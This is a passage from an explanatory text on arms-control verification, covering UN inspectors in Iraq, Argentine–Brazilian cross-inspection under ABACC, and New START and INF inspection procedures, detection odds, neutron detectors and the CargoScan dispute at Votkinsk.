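Iraq had no right to reject a named inspector, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country. So in the autumn of 1997, when Iraq wanted to keep out people it suspected, it ordered all the American inspectors to leave. UNSCOM pulled out most of the others in response, and inspections did not resume until Iraq backed down in late November. A right to object to individuals might have kept the dispute smaller, but Iraq would also have been tempted to use it against the inspectors who were best at uncovering concealment, such as Scott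 Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led many of the most intrusive searches.

Vetting every inspector would not have revealed the hidden listening equipment to Iraq either, because another government had altered the monitoring system.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give none back. These changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong at UNSCOM, but there was little time to test them, because UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of 2003.

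The IAEA's statute likewise forbids its inspectors to take outside instructions or disclose confidential information. Iran's agreement adds that the agency may not pass what it learns to any state, though it may give the Board specific information that the Board needs. This is awkward for Iran because the United States and other adversaries sit on the Board and read the Director General's reports. The rules also bind only the agency and its staff, so they cannot stop an intelligence service from trying to recruit an inspector.

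Iran's note of March 2024 raised the reverse problem, of intelligence going into the agency. Iran said that the questions about undeclared nuclear sites rested on forged documents from Israel, which had also sabotaged and threatened its nuclear plants. If that were so, a hostile government could choose where inspectors look without having anyone on the team. But the agency also took samples at three of the sites in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran replied that saboteurs might have planted the particles at one site. An inspectorate that refused all outside intelligence would avoid this argument but would have little chance of finding an undeclared site.

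### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil found another way to staff inspections. In the 1970s and 1980s they were regional rivals with military-backed nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each built an enrichment plant in secret. In July 1991, with civilian governments in both countries, they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

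Brazil and Argentina each propose inspectors, mostly specialists who work in their own nuclear institutions. A commission with two members from each country draws up the list, and ABACC's secretariat chooses people from it for each mission. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants. They answer to ABACC during a mission, and most return to their regular jobs afterwards. Brazilians and Argentines hold equal numbers of the permanent staff positions.

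The IAEA also inspects, under an agreement that Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991 and that took effect in 1994. Under it, the two agencies usually visit a plant together and coordinate to avoid duplicating work, but each reaches its own conclusions.

This arrangement combines features of the US–Soviet treaties and IAEA safeguards. As in the US–Soviet inspections, the inspectors are open about their national ties, so an Argentine plant manager knows that a Brazilian inspector has ties to Brazil. Either country can also retaliate if the other obstructs its inspectors. As at the IAEA, the inspectors work for a common body, which receives their findings and reports to both governments.

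It also eases the shortage of skilled people. ABACC can borrow engineers from the two countries' nuclear programmes instead of hiring dozens of full-time enrichment experts. But these engineers may be the people best able to use what they see. Brazil enriched uranium with centrifuges and Argentina by gaseous diffusion, so each had technology that the other might have wanted to study.

A two-country inspectorate can also fail if both governments decide to overlook a violation, which is less likely between enemies. Inspectors drawn only from those two countries might go along with the decision. Other states therefore had good reason to want the IAEA at the same plants, whatever Argentina and Brazil thought of each other.

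ABACC is weaker evidence about hostile states than it may look, because neither Argentina nor Brazil had nuclear weapons and their relations had improved well before they founded it in 1991. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. Cross-inspection helped preserve trust that the two governments had already begun to build. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union started inspecting each other while they still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other's territory, and they never set up a joint staff.

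## What inspectors may see, and how a visit is run

Once the two governments had accepted each other's inspectors, they had to agree on what the inspectors could look at. New START's negotiators set the most detailed rules for Type One inspections, which were visits to bases with missiles or bombers in service. Type Two inspections dealt mainly with missiles and launchers in storage, under repair or out of use. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* prescribes the procedure down to metres and minutes, and the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains the purpose of many steps.

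### From notice to arrival

The inspecting party had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed. The notice gave the arrival time and which of two airports the team would use, but not the base it would inspect. Each base was assigned to one of the airports, so the inspected party could narrow down the possible bases but did not know which one to prepare.

Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. The escort then had to say how many of the base's deployed missiles or bombers were there. If fewer than 50 percent of the land-based missiles, 30 percent of the submarine missiles or 70 percent of the bombers were there, the team leader could carry on, choose another base served by the same airport, or take the team home without using up one of the year's inspections. The thresholds ensured that inspectors could see a substantial part of the force at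 a base. The American commentary does not explain why the thresholds differ, but the likely reason is that submarines spend much of their time at sea, while bombers are usually at their base.

The inspected party had to freeze the base no later than an hour after the time for naming it. Missiles, mobile launchers and bombers could not leave, and neither could any closed vehicle or container big enough to hold a missile. Crews could not open closed silo doors or start installing or removing warheads. Submarines had to stay within the waters shown on the base's chart, which extended five kilometres from the shore, and could not enter dry dock. These rules were meant to let inspectors examine whatever was at the base when they named it. The inspected party could move something if an emergency required it, but the inspectors could then cancel without losing an inspection.

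Once the inspectors named the base, the inspected party had 24 hours to bring them there, up from nine under START I. *New START* (2010), a critique of the treaty by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the change gave Russia more time to hide or remove things. The American commentary says that the longer limit allowed for safe transport and meant that fewer teams arrived late because of bad weather.

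Heritage had a point, though the freeze covered all but the first of those 24 hours. Until the team arrived, the inspecting party could check the freeze only from outside, and a satellite is more likely to spot a convoy leaving than work inside a building. But the inspected party did not yet know which missile the team would choose. To be safe, it would have had to correct every overloaded missile at the base, which might be possible for two or three but much harder for twenty.

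### Declaration before selection

At the base, the escort had an hour to give a safety briefing and hand over a written declaration. For a missile base, the declaration gave the number of missiles of each type, the total number of warheads on them and the number on each missile. It also listed spare missiles and empty launchers, and came with a diagram showing where everything was.

Only then did the team leader choose one missile for a warhead count. The leader could also choose one launcher that the inspected party had declared empty, and if it held a missile, the team could count that missile's warheads too. At an air base the leader could choose up to three bombers. The freeze then ended for everything the team had not chosen, so most of the base could go back to normal work.

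The order matters because a declaration commits the inspected party before it knows which part the other side will test. Suppose a base has 50 missiles and ten of them carry more warheads than they should. If the inspectors chose a missile first, the inspected party could tell the truth about that one and lie about the rest. When it has to declare all 50 first, the inspectors may check any false entry, and a single random choice has a one in five chance of exposing the lie. If the declaration for the chosen missile is accurate, that is also some evidence about the 49 that nobody opened, because the inspected party could not have known they would go unchecked.

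According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), START I's warhead inspections confirmed only that a missile carried no more than the maximum number of warheads attributed to its type. Missiles with fewer warheads also passed, and the official totals came to far exceed the real ones. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the actual number below 2,200.

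### Counting under covers

A missile's warheads sit on its front section. Each is inside a re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Inspectors had to count the re-entry vehicles without learning how the other side designed them.

If the inspectors chose a missile in a silo, they first used a satellite receiver to confirm they were at the right silo. From a spot normally within 50 metres, they watched the door open and kept the silo's upper edge in view while the crew removed the missile's front section. The escort had to show them that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held a re-entry vehicle. Some inspectors could then look into the silo for up to three minutes each to confirm that the whole front section had come off. They followed the vehicle that carried it to the place set aside for the count.

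Before work began there, the inspectors checked that the room held no other re-entry vehicles. The crew could then do the sensitive work of preparing the front section out of their sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. When the front section was ready, each inspector could look at it for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the team could check the room again, in case the crew had removed a re-entry vehicle and left it there. Because the inspectors controlled what entered and left the room, the number of re-entry vehicles they counted should have matched the number on the missile.

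The covers could be rigid, soft or a combination of the two, and inspectors could view all of them before the crew put them on. Inspectors could also measure the rigid covers and the height and base diameter of the combined ones, but not the soft ones. The treaty's general rule was that covers must not hamper the count.

Russia had not always followed a similar rule under START I. A 2005 State Department report, quoted by Heritage, found that some Russian covers were so large that inspectors could not confirm that the missile was within its limit. As Heritage complained, New START still set no maximum size, so inspectors had to argue about a bad cover when they met one. Measuring a rigid cover beforehand would at least have shown whether it had room for two re-entry vehicles.

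The inspected party might also have passed off a warhead as a decoy or ballast, which missiles can carry and which did not count towards the treaty's limit. The team leader could therefore challenge any object that the escort called non-nuclear. The inspected party then had to satisfy the inspectors that the object was non-nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so if it wished.

### Protecting the rest of the base

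Inspectors could visit only the areas within the boundaries on site diagrams, which each government had supplied soon after signing the treaty. The inspected party drew these boundaries, but they had to enclose at least the structures intended for the missiles, launchers or bombers it had declared there. Except during the warhead count, inspectors could look into a building, vehicle or container within the boundary only if it was big enough to hold something the treaty covered, such as a missile's first stage. They could not look into a filing cabinet, or a crate that could have held a warhead but not a missile.

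The inspectors could speak to the base's staff only through the escort. According to the American commentary, this was to stop them from making requests directly to people outside the escort. Only the inspected party could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. It supplied and controlled the equipment the inspectors used to call their embassy. Journalists could cover a team only at the airport.

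Inspectors could not publicly disclose what they had learned unless both their own government and the inspected party agreed. This restriction continued after they stopped being inspectors. The treaty also kept the site diagrams, coordinates and missile serial numbers out of public view unless both sides decided otherwise.

Inspectors could still tell their own government everything they had seen. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the information a state needs to verify a treaty from the broader information its intelligence services want, but an experienced missile officer at a Russian base would have gathered some of both. The inspected party protected itself mainly by controlling what the inspectors saw.

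When the team finished, both sides signed a factual report. The inspectors then returned to the airport and had 24 hours to leave the country, unless they had announced at the start that they would go on to a second site.

### The odds of catching a false declaration

A random check can catch a false declaration even if inspectors see only a few missiles. Let f be the share of items that the inspected party has misdeclared. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one misdeclared item is therefore

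P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share misdeclared | 1 check | 10 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

New START allowed each side ten Type One inspections a year, so the last two columns correspond at best to one year and three years of warhead counts. If one missile in twenty is misdeclared, a year of inspections will probably miss it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the cheating state gains. In a force of 500 missiles, 5 percent is 25 missiles, and two extra warheads on each would add 50 warheads, against a limit of 1,550. To add 500 warheads this way, the state would have to misdeclare half its missiles, and ten checks would have a 99.9 percent chance of exposing it.

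According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. By that standard, inspections that often miss 50 extra warheads but almost never miss 500 may be good enough.

The checks are less reassuring if each missile can carry more undeclared warheads. With six extra warheads per missile, the state needs to misdeclare only 84 missiles to add 500 warheads, and the chance that ten checks will find at least one of them falls to 84 percent. This is the strongest part of Heritage's complaint that New START dropped START I's limits on the size and power of missiles.

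Real inspections also differ from the formula in several ways, some of which help the inspectors. Teams could use intelligence to choose a suspicious base or missile, which should work better than choosing at random. Under Type One, the treaty also allowed each side to inspect no more than two facilities twice in a year, which spread the visits out. Suppose the 500 missiles are at ten bases of 50 and all 25 misdeclared ones are at the same base. If inspectors visit each base once, their chance of finding a misdeclared missile is 50 percent instead of 40.

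Other departures from the formula's assumptions help a state that cheats. The formula assumes that inspectors can choose any missile, but they could not choose a missile on a submarine at sea or a mobile launcher away from its base. They also could not choose mobile launchers at a maintenance facility for a warhead count. Heritage feared that Russia would exempt much of its mobile force by labelling its bases as maintenance facilities, though it admitted that Russia had not yet declared any facilities under the treaty. If a state can keep all its misdeclared missiles in such places during visits, the real value of f is zero and extra checks will not find them.

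The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false count. If an oversized cover fools them half the time, ten checks have only a 22 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent violation. And f refers only to declared missiles. New START had no equivalent of START I's list of suspect sites, so missiles at a secret base would never have entered the sample.

### How many visits took place, and what a count showed

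New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of Type Two. START I had allowed 28, and critics saw the lower number as a retreat. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that a Type One inspection combined a warhead count with a check of the base's other data, which had taken two visits under START I. If each Type One inspection counts as two, the new total is also 28. Inspectors also had only 35 Russian facilities to cover instead of about 70. The treaty's defenders seem to have been right about the number of inspections, but this comparison leaves out other verification measures that New START dropped, such as the permanent monitors at Votkinsk.

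The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By October of the second treaty year, the United States had carried out 14 and Russia 12 (*New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*). The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives a total of 328 inspections, with none after 1 April 2020. Inspections never resumed, so that total is final. Nine full treaty years at 36 inspections a year would total 324, so the two sides must have used nearly their whole allowance.

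Each side therefore carried out roughly 90 Type One inspections, some of them presumably at air bases. If all 90 had been random warhead counts, they would have had a 99 percent chance of exposing a 5 percent violation that lasted throughout. The cumulative risk of detection probably discouraged cheating more than any single visit did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes these inspections as a deterrent.

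A successful count showed that one missile carried the declared number of re-entry vehicles on the day of the visit. It did not show that they contained nuclear warheads. New START did not require this, because it counted every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, even if it was conventionally armed. A crew could have added more re-entry vehicles the following week, and the count did not cover warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit.

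Counting bombers during visits to air bases helped to check the limit of 700 on deployed missiles and bombers. Looking for weapons inside the bombers added little, since each bomber counted as one warhead whatever it carried. Heritage thought this counting rule meant the visits served no purpose, but that overlooks the limit of 700.

Once the visits ended, the United States could no longer verify exactly how many warheads Russia had deployed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It could still use satellites to help judge the force as a whole, but not to check the number of warheads Russia gave for a particular missile.

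### Nuclear material and managed access

Routine IAEA inspections start from a different problem. A missile is a single object that inspectors can count, while a nuclear plant may handle its material as powder, liquid or gas. The agency therefore works like an auditor. The plant keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

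If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 60 and ships 50, it should have 110 left. A measured stock of 109 leaves one kilogram unexplained, which may be a theft or a measurement error. In a large plant, measurement errors can hide a much larger loss. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

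Cameras and seals help cover that gap, and also cover the time between visits. If the seal on a storage area is intact and the camera shows nobody entering, inspectors do not have to measure everything inside again. New START's inspectors mostly had to start afresh on each visit. One exception was a group of American bombers stored in Arizona. Russian inspectors could seal the bombers' weapons bays and look inside on a later visit if a seal was damaged.

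On routine inspections, agency staff may visit only agreed "strategic points" in a declared plant. This protects commercial secrets but leaves the rest of the site unexamined, which was no longer acceptable after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. The Additional Protocol lets the agency ask for access to other buildings and places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

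In return, the state may ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build a bomb, or for reasons of safety and physical security. The restrictions must not stop the agency from doing what it needs to do to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol does not specify how long inspectors may look or how close they may stand.

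Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has its own form of managed access, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. This limit works like New START's choice of one missile, because the state keeps most of its buildings closed but cannot know which ones it will have to open.

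New START's negotiators could write exact rules because they knew what the inspectors would inspect. Managed access has to work in places that nobody had in mind when the state signed, so the state and the inspectors bargain over the details at the time, and the state can use that bargaining to delay. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, where it suspected past experiments with explosives relevant to a bomb. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol then, and it did not let the agency in until September 2015. Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them. Satellite images had meanwhile shown extensive building and earth-moving at the site, and in December 2015 the agency concluded that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

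## Whose instruments are used, and how the other side checks them

A New START inspection team carried mostly hand tools. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, it could bring five measuring tapes, two compasses, two pocket calculators, ten torches and 100 uniquely identifiable seals, along with ten dosimeters to record radiation exposure. The inspected party supplied the plumb bobs, the camera and the satellite receivers. The two governments had agreed on the items and quantities in advance.

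A tape measure stores no data, and anyone who doubts a measurement can repeat it. Inspectors measured each dimension at least twice and accepted results within 3 percent of the declared figure. Electronic instruments were harder to trust because neither side could see what the other had put inside them.

### Examination and impoundment

The escort examined a team's equipment every time the team brought it into the country. Under New START, the inspected party could impound an item if, in its opinion, the item could "perform functions unconnected with the requirements of inspection activities". The inspected party did not have to show that anyone meant to misuse it. The item stayed in storage at the airport until the team took it home, and the governments could argue about it later in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for settling such questions.

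The INF Treaty used nearly the same test. Its *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, added a procedure for disagreements. The team leader could explain why inspectors needed the item. If the escort was still unconvinced, the item did not go to the site, and both leaders wrote down their views and sent them to their governments.

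Under both treaties, then, the inspected party could keep a disputed instrument from being used during that visit. A government could have abused this by impounding an instrument just before an awkward inspection, but the other government could have done the same in return. For the radiation detector, the most sensitive instrument, the inspected party also had to approve the model beforehand, which made a sudden objection harder to justify.

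Replacing equipment took longer the more the new item differed from the old one. To replace equipment with an identical item, the inspecting party sent a list with its notice of the visit. A different item with a similar purpose and characteristics needed agreement through diplomatic channels, and an item with a new purpose or different characteristics had to go to the commission. Inspectors could bring personal electronic devices into the country if the inspected party agreed, but the escort kept control of them and nobody could use them at the site.

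At Votkinsk the Americans were installing a permanent monitoring system, with cameras, computers, traffic lights and vehicle sensors. The Memorandum listed most of the equipment by maker and model, including ordinary Zenith computers and IBM printers. That probably made the equipment easier to check, since Soviet engineers could compare a delivered machine with another of the same model.

The Americans had to send an inventory ten days before each delivery and match every item to the agreed list. If Soviet officials examined the cargo at the airport, both sides sealed it afterward and checked the seals together when it reached Votkinsk. The Americans could not install anything until both sides had signed a joint inventory. They also had to hand over installation drawings and manuals and let Soviet officials watch the equipment at work. If any equipment turned out to do anything unconnected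 with the treaty, the Americans had to remove it from the country.

Inspectors could use their own radios while patrolling the plant's perimeter, but even these could not contain components that let them work on any frequency except the agreed one.

### Photographs

Under both the INF Treaty and New START, inspectors who wanted a photograph had to ask the escort to take it. INF escorts used the inspecting party's camera, which made duplicate instant prints, and each side kept one. Under New START, the inspected party also supplied the camera, which had to be a commercially available digital model of at least ten megapixels.

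The inspectors could request a photograph when they and the escort had not resolved a question about an object or building. They agreed on the angle with the escort, using the viewfinder or the camera's screen. The escort placed a measuring stick against the object, took the picture and printed it in colour. Once the inspectors confirmed that the print was sharp enough, the escort printed two more for the inspection report, and the team leader and an escort signed them.

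The inspectors left with a print that both sides had agreed on, while the inspected party kept the camera and its memory card. The inspected party could not easily have altered the picture, because the inspectors could compare the print with the object in front of them. But the inspectors could not enlarge the original file at home to look for something they had missed.

### A store that needed both sides to open it

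Radiation detectors stayed in the inspected country between visits, so each side had to guard against tampering by the other. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides kept the detectors in a "dual key" store at each airport where inspection teams entered the country, and could open it only when both were present.

New START also kept inspection equipment under joint control. The inspected party provided a secure room, where the equipment was stored in containers with the inspecting party's locks and seals. Representatives of both parties had to be present for access. Otherwise, the inspecting party could have swapped an approved detector for a modified one, or the inspected party could have altered a detector to give false readings.

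The room was still on the inspected party's territory, and a seal could reveal a break-in but not prevent one. The detector rules therefore specified what inspectors could do if they found signs of tampering.

### Who supplied the neutron detector

Under New START, the inspected party could use the neutron detector only to show that an object the inspectors had challenged, such as a decoy on a missile or a conventional weapon on a bomber, was not nuclear. The inspectors could not insist on a measurement, and the detector did not identify warheads.

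The two sides used the inspecting party's detector unless the commission agreed that the inspected party could use its own. The American set contained a modified commercial counter and helium-3 detectors custom-built by Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. For the Russian set, the annex specified minimum sensitivity, battery life and operating temperatures, and required separate software modes for searching and for timed counts.

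| | Inspecting party supplies the detector | Inspected party supplies the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Inspected party receives a sample of each model to buy or examine, and has 30 days to decide | Inspecting party receives a sample and design documents, and has 30 days to decide |
| Sets stored at each airport | One to three | One to three |
| Who may partly dismantle them | Inspected party | Inspecting party |
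| Who may test them afterwards | Inspecting party | Inspected party |
| Storage containers | Inspecting party's | Inspected party's, with the inspecting party's seals |
| Choice when a team arrives | One stored set, or a spare the team has brought | One or more of the stored sets |
| Signs of tampering on every container | Team may use its examined spare | Team may examine the sets again, delaying the choice of site by up to 12 hours |
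| Containers intact but no set works | Team may use its spare after an examination | The report records the fault and the inspection continues |

The side that had not supplied the detector could take it partly apart, using nondestructive methods, while the supplier's representatives watched. The supplier could then test it to make sure it still worked. When the inspecting party was the supplier, the inspected party had to finish its examination within eight hours of the detector sets' arrival at the examination point.

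Only an inspected party that supplied its own detector had to hand over documents on the detector's physical principles and design. The annex does not explain why, but the documents would have helped the inspectors check that the detector was not rigged to read low, since a low reading could have let a warhead pass undetected.

The INF rules let the inspected party choose which detector to examine, which New START's rules did not spell out. Before the first measurements, the inspecting party had to bring three detectors. The inspected party bought one of its choice and could study it for 30 days, while the other two stayed in storage for use. Because the inspecting party did not know which one would be chosen, it could not modify any of them without risking discovery. Under New START, the supplier handed over a sample, apparently of its own choosing. The right to partly dismantle every stored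 set made up for some of this.

On arrival, a New START team had up to four hours to check the containers, choose a set and test it. If the inspected party had secretly altered one of its three stored sets, it could not be sure that the inspectors would choose that one. Altering all three would have ensured that they chose an altered set, but would also have given them three chances to discover the tampering.

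### Testing the detector

The first test used only the neutrons that are always present in the surroundings. Inspectors took two background readings and compared the difference between them with their average:

difference = (larger reading − smaller reading) ÷ average of the two

The detector passed this test if its first two readings differed by no more than 30 percent of their average. Readings of 100 and 128 differ by 28, which is 25 percent of their average of 114, so the detector would pass. Readings of 100 and 140 differ by 40, which is 33 percent of their average of 120, so inspectors had to take a third reading and compare it in the same way with whichever of the first two was closer. If the third reading was 130, it would differ from 140 by 7 percent and the detector would pass, but if it was 200, the difference would be 35 percent and the detector would fail.

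Neutron counts vary by chance, so a working detector's readings sometimes fall outside the limit. Two readings differ by more than 30 percent about 3 times in 100 when the background averages 100 counts, and nearly 3 times in 10 when it averages 25. The third reading kept many working detectors from failing the check.

This test showed that the detector was steady, not that it was accurate. A device that always displayed a number near 100 would pass. The second test therefore used a small neutron source of known strength. When the inspecting party supplied the detector, inspectors placed the source against it, took two readings and calculated:

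sensitivity = (average reading with source − average background) ÷ (counting time × equivalent flux of source)

The equivalent flux was a fixed value marked on the source. The two readings could differ by no more than 30 percent of their average. The calculated sensitivity and the laboratory value marked on the detector could differ by no more than 15 percent of their average.

When the inspected party supplied the detector, inspectors normally tested it with the source one metre away. They recorded the first result and compared later results with it, again allowing a difference of 15 percent. The inspected party also supplied the source, but the other side could use its own dosimeters to confirm that the source emitted neutrons.

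After the first source test, inspectors could repeat it at most once every two years unless both sides agreed otherwise. Between source tests they had only the background test, which would not have exposed a detector altered to under-report strong sources. They had to rely on the seals to show that nobody had opened the detector.

### What the measurement could show

The team tested the detector again at the base. The escort then measured the background at least 50 metres from the missile's front section or the bomber, took the average of two readings, B, and worked out a comparison number:

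comparison number = B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number

If the background was 100 counts, the comparison number was 140. The inspectors chose which point on the object to measure and how far away to place the detector, between seven centimetres and two metres. The escort positioned the detector and took two readings. If the average reading was no higher than the comparison number, both sides accepted that the object was non-nuclear.

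When the background is B, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about √B, so the limit lies four standard deviations above the expected value. A harmless object would exceed it by chance about once in 30,000 measurements.

A high background made the test less sensitive. With a background of 100 counts, an object could add up to 40 and still pass, but with 400 it could add up to 80. If the average background exceeded 450 counts, the escort therefore had to find another place to measure it, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

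The result also depended on the counting time. Suppose the background is one neutron per second and the object adds one more. In ten seconds the expected background is 10 and the comparison number is 23, so a typical reading of 20 passes, but in 150 seconds the background is 150 and the comparison number is 199, so a typical reading of 300 fails. The inspecting party could choose any counting time between 5 and 150 seconds when it supplied the detector. If the inspected party supplied it, the commission set the time, so that the inspected party could not choose a count short enough to let the object pass.

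The counter could do the arithmetic automatically, but the inspected party could ask for a manual check. The annex does not give the inspectors the same right, although they could see the readings and had brought their own pocket calculators.

When a reading exceeded the limit, the two sides recorded it and the inspected party had failed to clear the object by this method, but the reading did not prove that the object was a warhead. A low reading was not conclusive either, because highly enriched uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium. The test was therefore better at ruling out a plutonium weapon than one that used only uranium.

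The procedure kept the detector away from the warheads. An escort measuring an object still on the missile could shield the detector from the neighbouring re-entry vehicles or move those vehicles at least 50 metres away. New START therefore did not need an information barrier.

INF inspectors had used neutron detectors for the harder task of telling whether a closed canister held a permitted SS-25 or a banned SS-20. The two sides first took benchmark readings from two missiles of each type, then opened one canister of each to confirm what was inside. On later visits, inspectors took readings at up to ten points on a horizontal plane and up to four along the top of the canister. They accepted the missile as permitted if every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the inspected party had to open the canister.

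At each inspection where they used the detectors, inspectors also chose one canister to be opened, even if all the readings were normal, so they never depended on the instrument alone.

### Finding the right silo

New START inspectors also needed to know that their hosts had brought them to the silo the inspectors had chosen. The inspected party supplied two satellite receivers for this and decided whether to use the American GPS or its Russian equivalent, GLONASS.

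The inspecting party checked the receivers near the airport. For each airport that served a silo base, each side had listed four reference points, at least two kilometres apart and within 20 kilometres of the place where the escort examined equipment. To agree on the coordinates of a new point, the parties took three readings with each of two receivers, switching the receiver off and on each time, and averaged all six.

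At the start of a visit, the escort chose one reference point and an inspector chose another. The receiver had to be correct at both points to within 12 seconds of arc in latitude and longitude (about 370 metres in latitude). If it failed this test, or could not connect to at least three satellites within 30 minutes, the inspected party had to replace it.

The inspectors then sealed the working receivers in a case, which the escort kept until the team reached the silo. There the inspectors checked the seal, then the escort opened the case and took the reading with an inspector. A broken seal or a wrong position went into the report, but the inspection continued.

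The inspected party could in principle have defeated this check, because it knew all four reference points and could have built a receiver that read correctly near the airport and falsely near a silo. The seal would not have exposed a fault that was there from the start. The annex prohibited interference with the navigation signals, but inspectors had no separate instrument for detecting it. The risk was probably acceptable because silos do not move and satellites can photograph them, so the inspecting party had other evidence of their locations.

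### The CargoScan dispute

The most serious argument over an INF instrument concerned CargoScan, a large American X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile plant. Lifflander explains in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (2012) that the Americans had to make sure nobody was smuggling out a banned SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25. The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two. The parties agreed that CargoScan would show the length and shape of the SS-25's second stage while the missile stayed in its canister inside a railcar.

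The Soviet Union did not want the Americans to see the rest of the missile, so the Memorandum limited the image to 339 centimetres of its length, just enough for the cylindrical part of the second stage and a margin at each end. Within that section, the Americans could image only the top and bottom edges, not the band extending 69.5 centimetres on either side of the missile's centre line. The edges were enough to measure the stage, while the middle would probably have revealed much more about its design.

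Both sides checked which part of the railcar was X-rayed. Soviet staff placed small radiation detectors on its exterior, both within and beyond the permitted area. Before each scan, an inspector and an escort confirmed that every detector read zero and tested two, chosen at random, with a known dose. Both sides read the detectors afterwards. If the image showed more than the permitted area, the Americans had to erase it in front of Soviet officials and scan again.

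The Soviet side could also shield the forbidden parts of the missile and use its own equipment to measure the strength of the X-rays. The Americans had to tell the Soviet side before switching the machine on. If CargoScan broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the Soviet side had caused the fault or it was due to events outside anyone's control. This rule protected the plant from long delays, but it also meant the Americans would lose evidence if the machine was unreliable.

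These rules did not define when the machine was ready. The Americans declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape and raised questions about joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector at Votkinsk, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that they also worried about what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal.

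The Memorandum's figures suggest that damage to the fuel was unlikely. The maximum dose rate was about 87 rads (units of absorbed radiation) a minute at three metres, the nearest permitted distance. The beam was less than two centimetres wide and the railcar moved past it at about 18 centimetres a second, so each part of the missile would have received about a tenth of a rad, less than a patient receives from a typical chest CT scan. Soviet engineers still had reason to check that the machine worked as described, since a fault could have exposed one spot for much longer.

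On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured the canister and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a nearby inspection building, where they watched it together for more than a week. Soviet officials said late delivery had already cost the plant $27,000 in fines.

On 9 March Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander used another treaty right and asked them to open the canister. Inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated a permitted SS-25. It then left without a scan. Two more railcars left the same day, also without scans and over American objections, after inspectors had examined them by hand.

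Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, but the Americans classified the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, according to Lifflander. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns while still letting CargoScan do everything the Memorandum allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

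The right to open the canister gave the Americans useful evidence about the first missile while the argument continued. Opening canisters could not completely replace CargoScan, because the Soviet Union did not want to expose every new missile to view. Without that right, however, the Americans would have had to either accept an unchecked missile or hold up a working factory until the two governments agreed.

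The two governments agreed not to use an X-ray machine at the American plant in Magna. Instead, Soviet inspectors could look at and measure every missile stage above an agreed size that left the plant. The United States accepted this closer viewing of its products in exchange for a check that needed little more than a tape measure. Either side could end the arrangement, and the Soviet Union could then install imaging equipment.

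## Measuring a secret object with a device both sides trust

New START's inspectors used a neutron detector only to check that an object was not nuclear. A treaty that required states to destroy warheads would need inspectors to check that a sealed container held a warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over scrap metal and keep the weapon. But the radiation that would identify a warhead also reveals details of its design, such as which isotopes it contains and how they are arranged. An adversary could use those details to judge how well the weapon works, and a third country could use them to build one.

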